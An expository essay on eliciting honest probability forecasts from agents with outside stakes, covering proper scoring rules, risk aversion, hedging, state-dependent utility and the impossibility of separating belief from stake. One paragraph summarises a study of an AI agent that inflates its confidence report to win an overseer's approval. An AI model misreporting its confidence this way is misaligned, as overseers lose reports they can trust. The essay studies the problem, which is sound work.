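# Eliciting forecasts from agents whose stakes differ across possible worlds

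## What scoring rules reward and what a stake is

Probability elicitation means asking a person, or lately an AI system, how likely something is and paying for the answer in a way meant to reward honesty. The usual tool is a scoring rule, a formula announced in advance that computes the forecaster's pay from the probability she reports and what then happens. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010) trace these rules to statisticians of the 1950s and list uses in meteorology, business, education and finance. The basic theory assumes that the forecaster cares about the outcome only because it affects this pay.

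Often that assumption is false. Say an investor hires an analyst to estimate the chance that a project will succeed, and the analyst owns shares in the company that runs it. If her report affects only her fee, she has no reason to exaggerate that chance, because success would raise the value of her shares by the same amount whatever she reported. The shares either leave her best report unchanged or lower it, because a lower report can insure her against the project's failure. But if the investor will fund the project only on a favourable forecast, exaggerating can raise the value of her shares.

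Cases like hers raise two questions. The first is when an outside interest shifts a forecast, and in which direction. The second is whether, if the shift is predictable, someone could deliberately give a forecaster an interest that makes the forecast more useful for a decision than an accurate one would be.

The second question is newer, and it matters because an accurate forecast can still lead to a bad decision. In an example from *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026), a manager must keep an old software system or deploy a new one, and an expert forecasts four outcomes for each, from "exceeds target" down to "major failure". The full forecast favours the old system. If the expert merges minor and major failures into a single outcome, every probability is still correct, but a manager who splits the merged probability evenly will deploy the new system. *Decision-Relevant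 Predictions* proposes having two experts compete over which outcomes to distinguish, which does not rely on distorting anyone's probabilities. Whether deliberate distortion could achieve something similar is a separate question.

### Worlds, beliefs and proper rules

A *world*, or state, is one of the mutually exclusive ways things may turn out. The analyst considers two worlds, one in which the project succeeds and one in which it fails. Her *subjective probability* of a world is her confidence in it, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Because this number describes her state of mind rather than the project, the investor has to ask her for it.

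A plausible payment formula can reward a forecaster for exaggerating. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a weather forecaster whose score equals the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, she expects to score 0.54 by reporting those probabilities and 0.70 by reporting a 100% chance of sun.

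A *proper scoring rule* avoids this because an agent that maximises expected pay can do no better than to report its true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reserve the term "strictly proper" for rules under which the honest report is the only best one. A flat fee, which is the same for every report, is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives the agent no incentive to report honestly.

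The most familiar proper rule is the quadratic one. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, write it for the investor and the analyst as

S(r, x) = 100[1 − (r − x)²],

where r is the probability of success that she reports, and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose she believes the chance of success is 0.75. Three of the reports open to her compare as follows.

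| Report | Pay if the project succeeds | Pay if it fails | Average, given her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.75 (honest) | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 75 |

A little algebra shows why honesty wins on average. If her belief is p, her expected pay from reporting r is

100[1 − p(1 − p)] − 100(r − p)².

She cannot influence the first part. The second part is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between her report and her belief, so it is zero only when the two are equal. The penalty is 6.25 for an error of 0.25 in either direction, as in the table, but only 0.25 for an error of 0.05. Because small misreports are penalized so lightly, even a weak outside interest can be enough to produce one.

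Under any proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected pay, plotted against her belief, is a curve that bulges downward. For the quadratic rule above, it falls from 100 at either end to 75 in the middle. The payments for a given report are the heights, at 1 (success) and at 0 (failure), of the line that touches the curve at that report. At 0.75 the line has height 81.25 and slope 50, which gives payments of 93.75 and 43.75. Neyman presents the general result, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1971, that any strictly convex curve yields a proper rule in this way and every proper rule comes from such a curve. If the forecaster misreports, her expected loss is the vertical gap, at her true belief, between the curve and the line for her report. This gap is known as a Bregman divergence.

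The curve also shows that these rules reward knowledge as well as honesty. An analyst with no idea either way can expect 75, and one who has done enough research to reach 0.75 or 0.25 can expect 81.25. Proper rules differ a good deal in how strongly they reward such research. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) shows that the quadratic rule can reward it far less than the best rule does. But all of these rules are designed for a forecaster who wants as much money as possible on average.

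### When the average is not all that counts

*Expected utility* is a more general account of what an agent maximises. It gives each outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the agent values it, multiplies that number by the agent's subjective probability of the outcome, and adds up the products. For the analyst the total is

p · u(pay if success) + (1 − p) · u(pay if failure),

where u turns money into utility. If every unit of money is worth the same to her, maximising this total is the same as maximising expected pay, and economists call her risk-neutral. If each further unit is worth less to her than the one before, she is *risk-averse*: she will accept a lower average in return for a smaller spread.

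Reporting 0.5 lowers a risk-averse analyst's average pay by 6.25, but it removes a gap of 50 between what she gets in success and what she gets in failure. Liu and Saona point out that if she is averse enough, she will prefer the sure 75 to the honest report, so the quadratic rule is not proper for her. She would have to be quite cautious. Under the exponential utility function they use, the sure 75 and the honest report tie for someone who would accept as little as a certain 26 in place of a coin toss for 100 or nothing. Even that person would do better to report about 0.63 than 0.5, because this keeps part of the extra pay.

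Risk aversion thus tends to move a report toward one half, though not all the way. Armantier and Treich prove that this happens under every proper rule that pays the same in both worlds for a report of one half, and that more risk-averse agents move their reports further. Risk aversion can have this effect even when an agent has no outside interest in the project, so a lower report than one expected is poor evidence of a stake.

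### Three kinds of stake

A *stake* is anything other than the forecasting pay that makes the agent's welfare, or the value of that pay, depend on the outcome. The term covers three situations, which distort forecasts under different conditions.

The analyst's shares are a fixed gain in one world, because they add the same amount to her wealth if the project succeeds, whatever she reports. Many forecasters have similar stakes. Armantier and Treich mention people predicting the stock market, inflation, a flood or a jury's verdict. If the analyst is risk-neutral, the gain doesn't affect her report, because adding a constant to the success payment doesn't change which report has the highest expected payment. If she is risk-averse, an extra unit of pay is worth less to her in success, where she is already better off, than in failure. She can therefore benefit from reporting a lower probability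 of success, which moves some of her pay into the failure world. The gain affects her report only by changing how much extra pay is worth to her, so the size of the effect depends on her utility function as well as on the size of the gain.

She is *hedging*, which means choosing a report or a bet that pays in the worlds where she is otherwise badly off. She is using the scoring rule as cheap insurance on her shares, so the report the investor receives reflects her insurance decision instead of her belief.

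Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, use the term "no-stakes condition" for cases where the agent has no outside interest in the outcome. Under this condition, paying in lottery tickets instead of money recovers the true belief even from an agent who is not risk-neutral, but it may not do so if the agent has a stake. Any payment scheme that claims to recover a belief therefore has to deal with risk aversion and stakes separately.

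Pay can also be worth more to an agent in one world than in another for reasons unrelated to her wealth there. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) describes an expert whom an outsider consults about an election in her own country. She believes a certain candidate will win, and considers his victory such a disaster that no payment would matter to her if it happened. Only her pay if he loses counts, so under the quadratic rule her best report is that he has no chance of winning. This happens even if she is not risk-averse.

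Someone reading the forecast can't tell whether a report of zero comes from a person who dreads the outcome or one who thinks it impossible. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, raises the same difficulty about American partisans, who disagree widely when asked which party will win an election. They may hold different beliefs, or they may hold fairly similar ones and exaggerate in favour of their own side. Tsakas classes several explanations for exaggeration as state-dependent preferences, including the wish to cheer for one's party. That seems a little too broad, because the pleasure of cheering comes from making the report and could be there whichever party won. Still, the reader faces the same difficulty, which raises the question of whether any set of choices could separate belief from stake.

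Unequal value of pay is also the kind of stake that a designer could most easily create on purpose. A principal who cannot give an agent shares or political convictions can still promise to pay more for the same score in some worlds than in others. If the resulting tilt in the report is predictable, the principal might be able to use it, which is why the second of the two opening questions is interesting.

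The remaining kind of stake is a gain from the decision that the report brings about. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a small-town mayor who asks the local weather forecaster about the coming weekend. The mayor will rent a private banquet hall for a ceremony if the reported probability of rain is above some threshold, and will otherwise hold the ceremony in the park. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.4, and the mayor pays by the quadratic rule above. Reporting just over 0.5 lowers the forecaster's expected score by about 1 point out of 100, so exaggerating is profitable if the kickback is worth noticeably more than that.

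A forecaster who cares about the decision based on the forecast will shift the report even if they are risk-neutral and value money equally in rain and in sunshine. This problem disappears if nobody acts on the forecast, whereas the problems caused by the analyst's shares and the election expert's dread remain. Boutilier's other examples are a corporate division that misreports demand to steer research money to itself and a hiring committee member who misstates the odds that a candidate will go elsewhere.

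The same structure now appears in the oversight of AI systems. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, model an AI agent that reports its confidence that an action will succeed. A proper scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, and an overseer uses the same report to decide whether to permit the action. They argue that the overseer creates the conflict, because separating actions worth approving from the rest takes an approval rule that responds sharply to the report, and a sharp response makes it worthwhile for the agent to inflate the report. But in their model the inflation is regular enough that the overseer can correct for it by raising the approval threshold, provided the agent doesn't value approval too much relative to accuracy. This gives some support to the idea that a distorted report can still be useful. Another response is to change the reward by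 using decision scoring rules, which are formulas for rewarding forecasts that also determine the action.

A *prediction market* gathers forecasts from many people by letting them trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens. The price serves as a shared estimate of the event's probability. Traders can have the same outside interests as a lone forecaster, and one who wants insurance against the event may pay more for a contract than their beliefs alone would justify.

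A *decision market* is a prediction market on what would happen under each available action, and its prices guide the choice among them. Boutilier credits the term to the economist Robin Hanson. Only the chosen action is taken, so nobody can check the forecasts about the others, and a trader who favours one action has a reason to move the prices in its favour.

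## How a stake changes the report that pays best

An agent's report is distorted when the pay for forecasting is worth more to her in some worlds than in others. Without that difference, she can care a great deal about how things turn out and still have every reason to forecast honestly. In the simplest case, nobody acts on the forecast, and each further unit of pay is worth as much to her as the last within any one world, though the value of a unit may differ between worlds.

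### The tilted probability

Number the worlds 1, 2 and so on, and write pᵢ for the agent's subjective probability of world i. Her report, q, is now a list of probabilities with one entry qᵢ for each world, and a strictly proper rule pays her S(q, i) if world i comes about. The value of pay in that world, mᵢ, is how much one more unit of forecasting pay is worth to her there. She picks the report that maximises

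p₁m₁S(q, 1) + p₂m₂S(q, 2) + …

Without the weights m, this would be her ordinary expected pay. The products pᵢmᵢ need not add up to one, but dividing each of them by their total, M, turns them into probabilities. Call these tᵢ. The sum then equals

M × [t₁S(q, 1) + t₂S(q, 2) + …].

M does not depend on what she reports, so her best report is the one that maximises the bracket. But the bracket is the expected pay of a risk-neutral agent who has no stake and whose beliefs are t. Under a strictly proper rule, that agent has exactly one best report, which is t. So the agent with the stake reports

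qᵢ = pᵢmᵢ / (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …).

This is the *tilted probability*, the true probability multiplied by the value of pay and rescaled so that the total is one. With two worlds it is easier to work in odds, meaning the probability of the event divided by the probability that it does not happen. If m₁ is the value of pay when the event happens and m₀ its value when it doesn't, then

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀.

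Suppose the agent believes the event has a probability of 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9), and pay is worth three times as much to her if it happens. Her best report is then 0.25 (odds of 3 to 9). Under the quadratic rule with a maximum of 100, moving from 0.10 to 0.25 raises her pay from 19 to 43.75 if the event happens and lowers it from 99 to 93.75 if it doesn't. Her average pay falls by 2.25 points, but she gets more if the event happens, which is when she values pay most.

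The derivation used only the fact that the rule is strictly proper, so every strictly proper rule produces the same tilt as the quadratic rule. Multiplying all the payments by ten doesn't change the tilt either. With the same threefold ratio, she reports 0.75 when she believes 0.50 and about 0.96 when she believes 0.90, but she reports beliefs of 0 and 1 unchanged. New evidence that doubles the odds she believes also doubles the odds she reports, so an investor who doesn't know her stake can still learn how much the evidence changed her odds, as long as the stake hasn't changed.

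With more than two worlds, the tilt preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two worlds where pay is worth the same to her. Say she gives three worlds probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and pay is worth four times as much to her in the last as in the others. She reports about 0.31, 0.19 and 0.50. Her report for the last world is far above her belief, but the other two are still in the ratio of five to three. Anyone who knew the relative value of pay to her in each world could recover all three beliefs by dividing each report by that value and rescaling the results to sum to one. A designer who set those values could use the same formula to choose the tilt.

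Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, works through an extreme case. A neurological illness has paralysed a man, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth far more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. She is willing to pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Since she thinks that outcome is 90% likely, this price implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Multiplying her 1 to 9 odds of his recovery by 81 gives 81 to 9, so she reports a 90% chance of recovery.

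A factor of 81 is unrealistically large, and Tsakas presumably chose it to keep the numbers simple. But the example also shows how hard the tilt would be to notice. Someone who assumed that money was worth the same to her whether or not she recovered would infer a 90% chance of recovery from the insurance price alone, and her report would seem to confirm it.

### Stakes that drop out

Now let the agent also receive a fixed amount Aᵢ in world i, whatever she reports. Her expected total is

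(p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + …) + (p₁m₁S(q, 1) + p₂m₂S(q, 2) + …).

The report q does not appear in the first bracket, so a fixed stake does not change the best report. While the analyst is risk-neutral, her best report is therefore the same whether her shares would bring her fifty dollars or fifty million if the project succeeds.

The argument requires Aᵢ to be fixed, which rules out cases like Boutilier's weather forecaster, whose kickback depends on the report. The agent must also be unable to change the outcome, and Armantier and Treich assume throughout that she cannot influence p.

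It also matters whether the fixed gain is money or something else. Suppose a voter would simply be happier if her candidate won, and an extra hundred dollars would mean as much to her after a defeat as after a victory. Her happiness then adds a constant to her utility in one world. This doesn't affect which report is best for her, even if she is risk-averse about money.

Tsakas derived a formula in 2021 for agents paid in lottery tickets, where the score is a chance of winning a fixed prize. In this formula, the value of pay in each world is the agent's utility if she wins the prize minus her utility if she doesn't, so anything that raises both by the same amount cancels. She overstates the probability of a world only if the prize makes more difference to her there than in other worlds. Strong feelings about an outcome are therefore weaker grounds for suspecting a forecast than they might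 seem, at least when pay is the only reason to misreport.

### How risk aversion brings a fixed stake back

A fixed gain in money, by contrast, gives a risk-averse agent a reason to hedge, as the analyst's shares did. How far her report moves depends on her *marginal utility*, u′(W), the extra utility she gets from one more unit of money when her wealth is W. Her marginal utility falls as W rises.

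Let Wᵢ be her outside wealth in world i, and suppose the forecasting pay is tiny by comparison. Her utility in that world is then very nearly

u(Wᵢ) + u′(Wᵢ) × S(q, i).

The first term is fixed, so it drops out as before. The second is forecasting pay weighted by her marginal utility, so the tilted-probability formula applies with mᵢ = u′(Wᵢ).

Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility, a standard example of risk aversion, so her marginal utility at wealth W is 1/W. She will have 400 if the event happens and 100 if it doesn't. A little extra money is worth a quarter as much to her if the event happens, so her best report has a quarter of the odds she believes. If she believes the event has a probability of 0.5, she reports 0.2. Paying her in lottery tickets would not help much. If the prize is 100, winning it raises her log wealth by 0.22 when the event happens and by 0.69 when it doesn't,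 so her best report is about 0.24.

When the forecasting pay is not tiny, it affects her marginal utility too. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, show that a risk-averse agent whose only income is the score still reports her beliefs weighted by marginal utility, for any number of outcomes. But the weights depend on the payments, which depend on the report, so she has to solve for the weights and the report together.

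They also show that risk aversion can push a reported probability past the equal-probability value, not just towards it. One of their agents believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, but reports about 0.35 for the first, which is above one third. They prove that, with more than two outcomes, a firm that takes such reports at face value can turn down a project when the forecaster is more optimistic and accept it when she is less optimistic.

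For two outcomes, Armantier and Treich derive the condition that her best report must satisfy. Under any proper rule, raising the report slightly increases the payment if the event happens in proportion to 1 − q, and reduces the payment if it doesn't in proportion to q. A risk-averse agent stops where the expected gain in utility equals the expected loss:

p(1 − q) × u′(W₁ + S₁(q)) = (1 − p)q × u′(W₀ + S₀(q)).

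Here S₁ and S₀ are the payments with and without the event, and W₁ and W₀ are her outside wealth. Armantier and Treich set W₀ to zero and treat W₁ as a bonus that she receives if the event happens. Raising the bonus makes her richer in that world, which lowers the marginal utility on the left, so she has to lower q to restore the balance. A bonus on an event therefore lowers its reported probability, under every proper rule and for every risk-averse agent. In their laboratory test, subjects' reports moved in this direction, but less than the theory predicts.

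Her best report is honest (q = p) when her total wealth, including her pay for that report, is the same in both worlds, because the two marginal utilities are then equal and cancel in the condition. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum of 100 and no bonus, this happens at a belief of 0.5. A bonus of 50 moves that point to 0.25. She then overstates the probability at beliefs below 0.25 and understates it at beliefs above 0.25. With a bonus of 100 or more, she understates every probability between 0 and 1.

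A stake can thus improve a forecast. Without the bonus, risk aversion would lead the forecaster to overstate the probability of an unlikely event. The bonus lowers her report, and Armantier and Treich note that for any belief up to 0.25, the bonus of 50 brings the report closer to her belief than no bonus would. I doubt this is much use in practice, since choosing a helpful bonus requires a rough idea of the belief in advance.

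### Why smaller payments need not help

Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that small forecasting rewards are not enough to make an honest report pay best once the analysis includes the rest of the expert's fortune. They also required that this fortune be independent of the event. The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti had favored small rewards because almost everyone is close to risk-neutral about small sums, a view he called the hypothesis of rigidity.

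The agent with 400 or 100 shows why the extra requirement matters. Solving Armantier and Treich's condition for her logarithmic utility and the quadratic rule gives these reports:

| True belief | Tiny pay | Pay of up to 100 | Pay of up to 1,000 | Pay that dwarfs her wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

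For all three beliefs, tiny payments give the worst report. They make her nearly risk-neutral about the score but don't narrow the gap in her wealth between the two worlds, so that gap distorts her report in full. Larger payments narrow the gap, because a low report pays her more in the world where she is poor. But they also make the score riskier, which pushes her report towards one half. With a belief of 0.2, raising the maximum payment from 100 to 1,000 moves her report from about half her belief to slightly above it. Very large payments bring her report back to her belief only when that belief is 0.5.

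Even when an agent has no stake, smaller payments can fail to bring her reports closer to the truth. Armantier and Treich show that the effect depends on her *relative risk aversion*, which measures how much she dislikes gambling with a given fraction of her money. If it rises with income, smaller payments bring her reports closer to the truth, and if it falls, they move her reports further away. If it is constant, the size of the payments has no effect.

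One of their examples, which has an exact solution, is an agent with logarithmic utility and no other income who is paid by the spherical rule, a proper scoring rule. The odds she does best to report are the square root of the odds she believes. If she believes 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, she does best to report 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, regardless of the maximum payment.

This seems to conflict with the older result that reports become honest as payments approach zero. Armantier and Treich reconcile the two by pointing out that the older result assumes an agent with some wealth besides the payments. Her report does become honest in the limit, but it can get worse before it gets better as the payments shrink, so an experimenter who halves the pay may get a less honest report.

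A flat fee, paid in every world on top of the score, may help more. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that it reduces the distortion from risk aversion if the agent minds a gamble of a given size less as she gets richer. The same reasoning applies to a stake. If the agent with 400 or 100 receives a further 900 in both worlds, and her forecasting pay is tiny, her report rises from 0.20 to about 0.43, so even a large fee corrects it only partly. The fee would not change the report of an agent with exponential utility, because adding the same sum to every outcome never changes how she ranks gambles. Liu and Saona chose exponential utility partly for this property.

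### When the agent can also bet

So far the agent's stake has been given. Armantier and Treich also let her choose it. She receives some money and may bet any part of it on the event. Each unit she bets earns a profit of k if the event happens and is lost otherwise. Over a whole range of beliefs, her best report is then

q = 1/(1 + k),

which does not depend on her belief at all.

This is because she can now move money between worlds in two ways. With a bet, she gives up one unit if the event fails and gains k units if it happens. By raising her report q, she gives up q if the event fails for every 1 − q she gains if it happens. If one offered better terms, she could use it more and the other less, and end up richer in both worlds. She therefore adjusts her report until the terms match, which means (1 − q)/q = k. The resulting report is the probability at which the bet would break even, and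 her belief affects only how much she bets.

A wide range of beliefs can lead to the same report. For example, an agent might have logarithmic utility and no other wealth, receive 100 to bet with, and face the quadratic rule with a maximum of 100. If the bet pays even money, every belief from 0.50 to about 0.79 leads to a report of exactly 0.50. If it pays three to one, every belief from about 0.20 to 0.61 leads to a report of 0.25.

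If her belief is below the range, she bets nothing. If it is above the range, she bets everything, and the bet works like a fixed bonus paid if the event happens. Her report then rises with her belief again but stays below it. At odds of three to one, she bets even when she thinks the chance is only 0.22. She expects to lose money on the bet, but she takes it because the scoring rule pays her more if the event fails when she reports 0.25, and the bet offsets some of that risk. So the bet distorts her report, and the forecasting pay also distorts her bet.

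A risk-neutral agent would bet everything or nothing, depending on whether the odds were in her favour, and report her true belief. But if she is risk-averse, an investor who sees only her report may learn nothing except the odds she was able to get. Kadane and colleagues likewise mention "particularly extreme results" in an example with a market at equilibrium. Hiring a forecaster with no interest in the outcome is not a complete safeguard. Armantier and Treich point out that she may look for a hedge after she has reported, and the prospect of one can change what she reports.

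### When reports stay honest

Armantier and Treich credit the no-stake condition to a 1988 article by Kadane and Winkler. By that definition, an agent has a stake if her final wealth would depend on the event even without forecasting pay. The analyst who owns shares therefore has a stake, but the paralysed man's wife need not, because her wealth may stay the same if he recovers. Tsakas (2022) uses "no stakes" more broadly, also requiring money to be worth the same to the agent in every world, and this broader condition is necessary for honest reporting.

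Assume a strictly proper rule, an agent who maximises expected utility and cannot influence the outcome, and a report that changes nothing she cares about except her pay. Her best report is then her true belief in these cases:

- Every unit of pay is worth the same to her, in every world and at every level of wealth. Fixed stakes and side bets make no difference, however large they are, and neither does the size of the forecasting pay.
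- She is risk-averse, has no stake in the broad sense and no opportunity to hedge, and receives her score in lottery tickets. Happiness or regret about the outcome does no harm if it leaves the worth of money unchanged.
- She is risk-averse, has no stake and no opportunity to hedge, and the forecasting pay is very small next to her other wealth. Her report is then only approximately honest.
- She is risk-averse and has a fixed stake in money, but her total wealth after an honest report happens to be the same in every world. With two worlds, this occurs at one belief at most.

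## Why choices alone cannot separate belief from stake

If the investor knew how much pay was worth to the analyst in each world, he could undo the tilt in her report by division. He cannot learn this from her other choices, such as which bets she accepts and what insurance she buys, because her stake tilts them in the same way as it tilts the report. Even with a complete record of those choices, he could not work out what she believes.

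### Dollars and yen

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published the best-known demonstration in 1990. In their example, an agent does not know whether a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen on some future day. She is equally happy with any of three tickets, each of which pays one dollar in a different one of these possible worlds. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in every world will conclude that she gives each world a probability of 1/3.

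Another observer offers her tickets in yen. A dollar is 100 yen in the first world, so a ticket paying 100 yen there is as good to her as the dollar ticket. By the same reasoning, it is also as good as a ticket paying 125 yen in the second world or 150 yen in the third. If this observer assumes that a yen is worth the same to her everywhere, he has to conclude that she thinks the first world likeliest, because she accepts the smallest prize there. Her probabilities must satisfy

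100P₁ = 125P₂ = 150P₃,

which gives 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37. Tickets that pay in bundles of one dollar and 125 yen would suggest yet another set of probabilities:

| Yen to the dollar | Implied by dollar bets | Implied by yen bets | Implied by bets in bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 125 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 150 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

An agent whose bets in dollars and yen imply different probabilities has not contradicted herself, since every yen ticket is worth a definite number of dollars in the world where it pays. The dollar figures could be her beliefs and the yen figures those beliefs reweighted by the number of dollars a yen buys in each world, or the yen figures could be her beliefs and the dollar figures the reweighted ones. A strictly proper scoring rule would not settle which are her beliefs, because she would report different numbers depending on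 whether it paid in small sums of dollars or yen. Choosing dollars because she lives in New York, or yen because she lives in Tokyo, relies on knowledge of where people shop that doesn't come from their bets.

The choice of unit can also change which decision an agent prefers. In *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011) examine how the currency of a loss affects the ranking of decisions, which statisticians can easily miss if they treat losses as plain numbers. Suppose one decision loses 12 units in the 100-yen world, another loses 13 units in the 150-yen world, and neither loses anything elsewhere. If the units are dollars, the agent prefers the first decision, with an expected loss of 4 against 4.3. If they are yen, she prefers the second, with an expected loss of 3.5 against 4.9.

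### The general result

Nothing here depends on currencies. Let P be an agent's probabilities and u her utility for money, which for now is the same in every world. A bet that pays fᵢ in world i has an expected utility of

P₁u(f₁) + P₂u(f₂) + …

Now take any other list of probabilities, P\*, that gives a positive number to the same worlds. In each world, multiply her utility by Pᵢ/P\*ᵢ and call the result u\*ᵢ. Then

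P\*ᵢ × u\*ᵢ(fᵢ) = P\*ᵢ × (Pᵢ/P\*ᵢ) × u(fᵢ) = Pᵢu(fᵢ).

Each term of the sum is unchanged, so an agent with beliefs P\* and utilities u\* gives every bet the same expected utility as an agent with beliefs P and utilities u. The two would therefore always make the same choices.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, applies this to someone who will get one cash prize if an event happens and a different one if it doesn't, and who doesn't mind which prize goes with which outcome. Her choices are consistent with believing the event has a probability of 1/2, which is the usual conclusion, but they are equally consistent with a probability of 1/3 if money is worth twice as much to her when the event happens.

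P\* can also be the same for everybody. Say a Democrat bets as if her candidate had a 0.8 probability of winning, and a Republican bets as if that probability were 0.2. Both may believe the probability is 0.5 and value money four times as much if their own side wins. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that an observer could attribute one shared belief in this way to all agents who satisfy the standard axioms, however differently they behave.

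Seidenfeld and his co-authors wrote that choices constrain the probabilities only by showing which worlds the agent considers impossible. Baccelli shows that choices reveal even less than that. An agent who ignores what a bet pays in some world need not think that world impossible, as the case of the election expert showed. Her choices show only that a world's probability is above zero if she cares what a bet pays there, and below one if she doesn't.

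An agent's choices are much more informative about what she wants than about what she believes. Multiplying her utility within a world by a positive constant changes neither her ranking of payoffs there nor her aversion to risk. So an observer can learn her attitude to gambles in each world where she cares about money without learning how likely she thinks any of those worlds is.

### Stakes that show and stakes that don't

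An observer can sometimes tell from choices alone that an agent's stakes differ across possible worlds. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli imagines a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes equally likely. If she lives, his utility for a sum of money is the sum itself, but if she dies, he will become cautious and his utility will be its square root. An observer lets him bet either on her death or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. He prefers the less likely event when the prize is 100, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100, but prefers to bet on her death when the prize is 9, because 0.5 × √9 is more than 0.1 × 9. His view of which event is likelier appears to change with the size of the prize, so the observer can tell that something other than belief is affecting his choices.

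If his wife's death halved the value of every sum of money to him, his preferences would never reverse like this. His choices would meet every consistency requirement in Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, the standard foundation for inferring beliefs from choices, and the observer would confidently infer the wrong belief. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, thinks that economists often confuse the claim that an agent's choices can be described as if money had the same value to her in every world with the claim that it does have the same value. Experiments of this kind can check only the first claim.

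Scoring rules have the same problem. A scoring rule is a menu of bets, one for each possible report, so a report is just one more piece of choice data, as Tsakas puts it in his work on misreporting. Karni and Safra (1995) showed in *The Impossibility of Experimental Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities* that if an agent may have stakes the experimenter cannot see, no payment scheme is sure to recover her belief.

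A hidden sum of money can make two agents with different beliefs choose identically, even when utility for total wealth is the same in every world. Suppose an agent has exponential utility, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to her for every 100 dollars she gains. She believes an event has a probability of 0.5 and, unknown to the experimenter, will receive 200 dollars if it happens. Another agent has the same utility function and no stake, and believes the probability is 0.2. If the event happens, the 200 dollars makes any further payment worth a quarter as much to the first agent. She therefore bets as if her odds were 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 1, and 1 to 4 are the second agent's odds. The two agents rank all bets alike and would give the same report under any scheme, whether it paid in money or in lottery tickets.

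With some other utility functions, such as logarithmic utility, a hidden stake changes the agent's attitude to risk as well as the value of a dollar, so large enough bets could reveal it. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) describes procedures that either infer the stake from earlier choices or rely on utility being bounded. Inferring the stake from earlier choices would still not distinguish the two exponential agents.

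### Settling on a yardstick

The oldest reply is to assume that some payoff has the same value in every world and to define belief by bets in that payoff. De Finetti did this for agents who are neutral about risk. Savage allowed for risk aversion, as long as it was the same in every world. In a letter to Savage, the game theorist Robert Aumann objected with the case of the man whose wife needs an operation. Savage conceded that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas).

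The philosopher Frank Ramsey had earlier proposed starting from an event that the agent does not care about in itself, which he called ethically neutral. If she also doesn't mind which of two prizes she gets if the event happens and which she gets if it doesn't, she must give the event a probability of one half, and it can then be used to measure everything else. Baccelli replies that this assumes the problem is already solved. An observer can see that she is indifferent about the prizes, but an agent who gave the event a probability of 1/3 and had twice as much at stake if it happened would be indifferent too. The observer therefore has to assume that she has no stake in the event.

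The harm the assumption does depends on what the forecast is for. Tsakas returns to the paralysed man's wife, who privately gives him a 10% chance of recovery but buys insurance as if it were 90%. A company that only wants to predict which insurance she will buy can safely use the 90%. It would go wrong if it used that figure to predict whether she will book a holiday for next summer, and so would a doctor who took it as her opinion of her husband's chances. Anyone who wants to act on a forecast, rather than predict the forecaster's behaviour, needs some reason beyond her choices to think that pay is worth the same to her in every world. In practice, this usually means choosing a forecaster whom they trust to have no connection to the event.

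### Evidence from beyond the bets

Several economists have tried to replace the assumption with more evidence. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add the preferences the agent would have if the worlds had stated probabilities. Suppose someone asks the wife to imagine that recovery and continued paralysis are equally likely. In Tsakas's version of the story, she would then give up as much as 81 dollars in the world where her husband stays paralysed for one more dollar in the world where he recovers. Because the question fixes the probabilities, the 81 must reflect only the relative value of money to her in the two worlds. Dividing her actual betting odds of 9 to 1 in favour of recovery by 81 gives her true belief, which is odds of 1 to 9.

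The method requires the forecaster to set her own opinion aside and say what she would do in a situation that will never arise, and her answer can't be checked by paying her. It also has a technical weakness. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) finds that the 1983 system does not guarantee a unique belief, because it relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities. A different set of axioms by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. Baccelli bases his solution on a theorem by the same two economists, and argues that any complete solution must draw on preferences that are not choices. If he is right, anyone who needs a forecast must at some point rely on what the forecaster says about herself.

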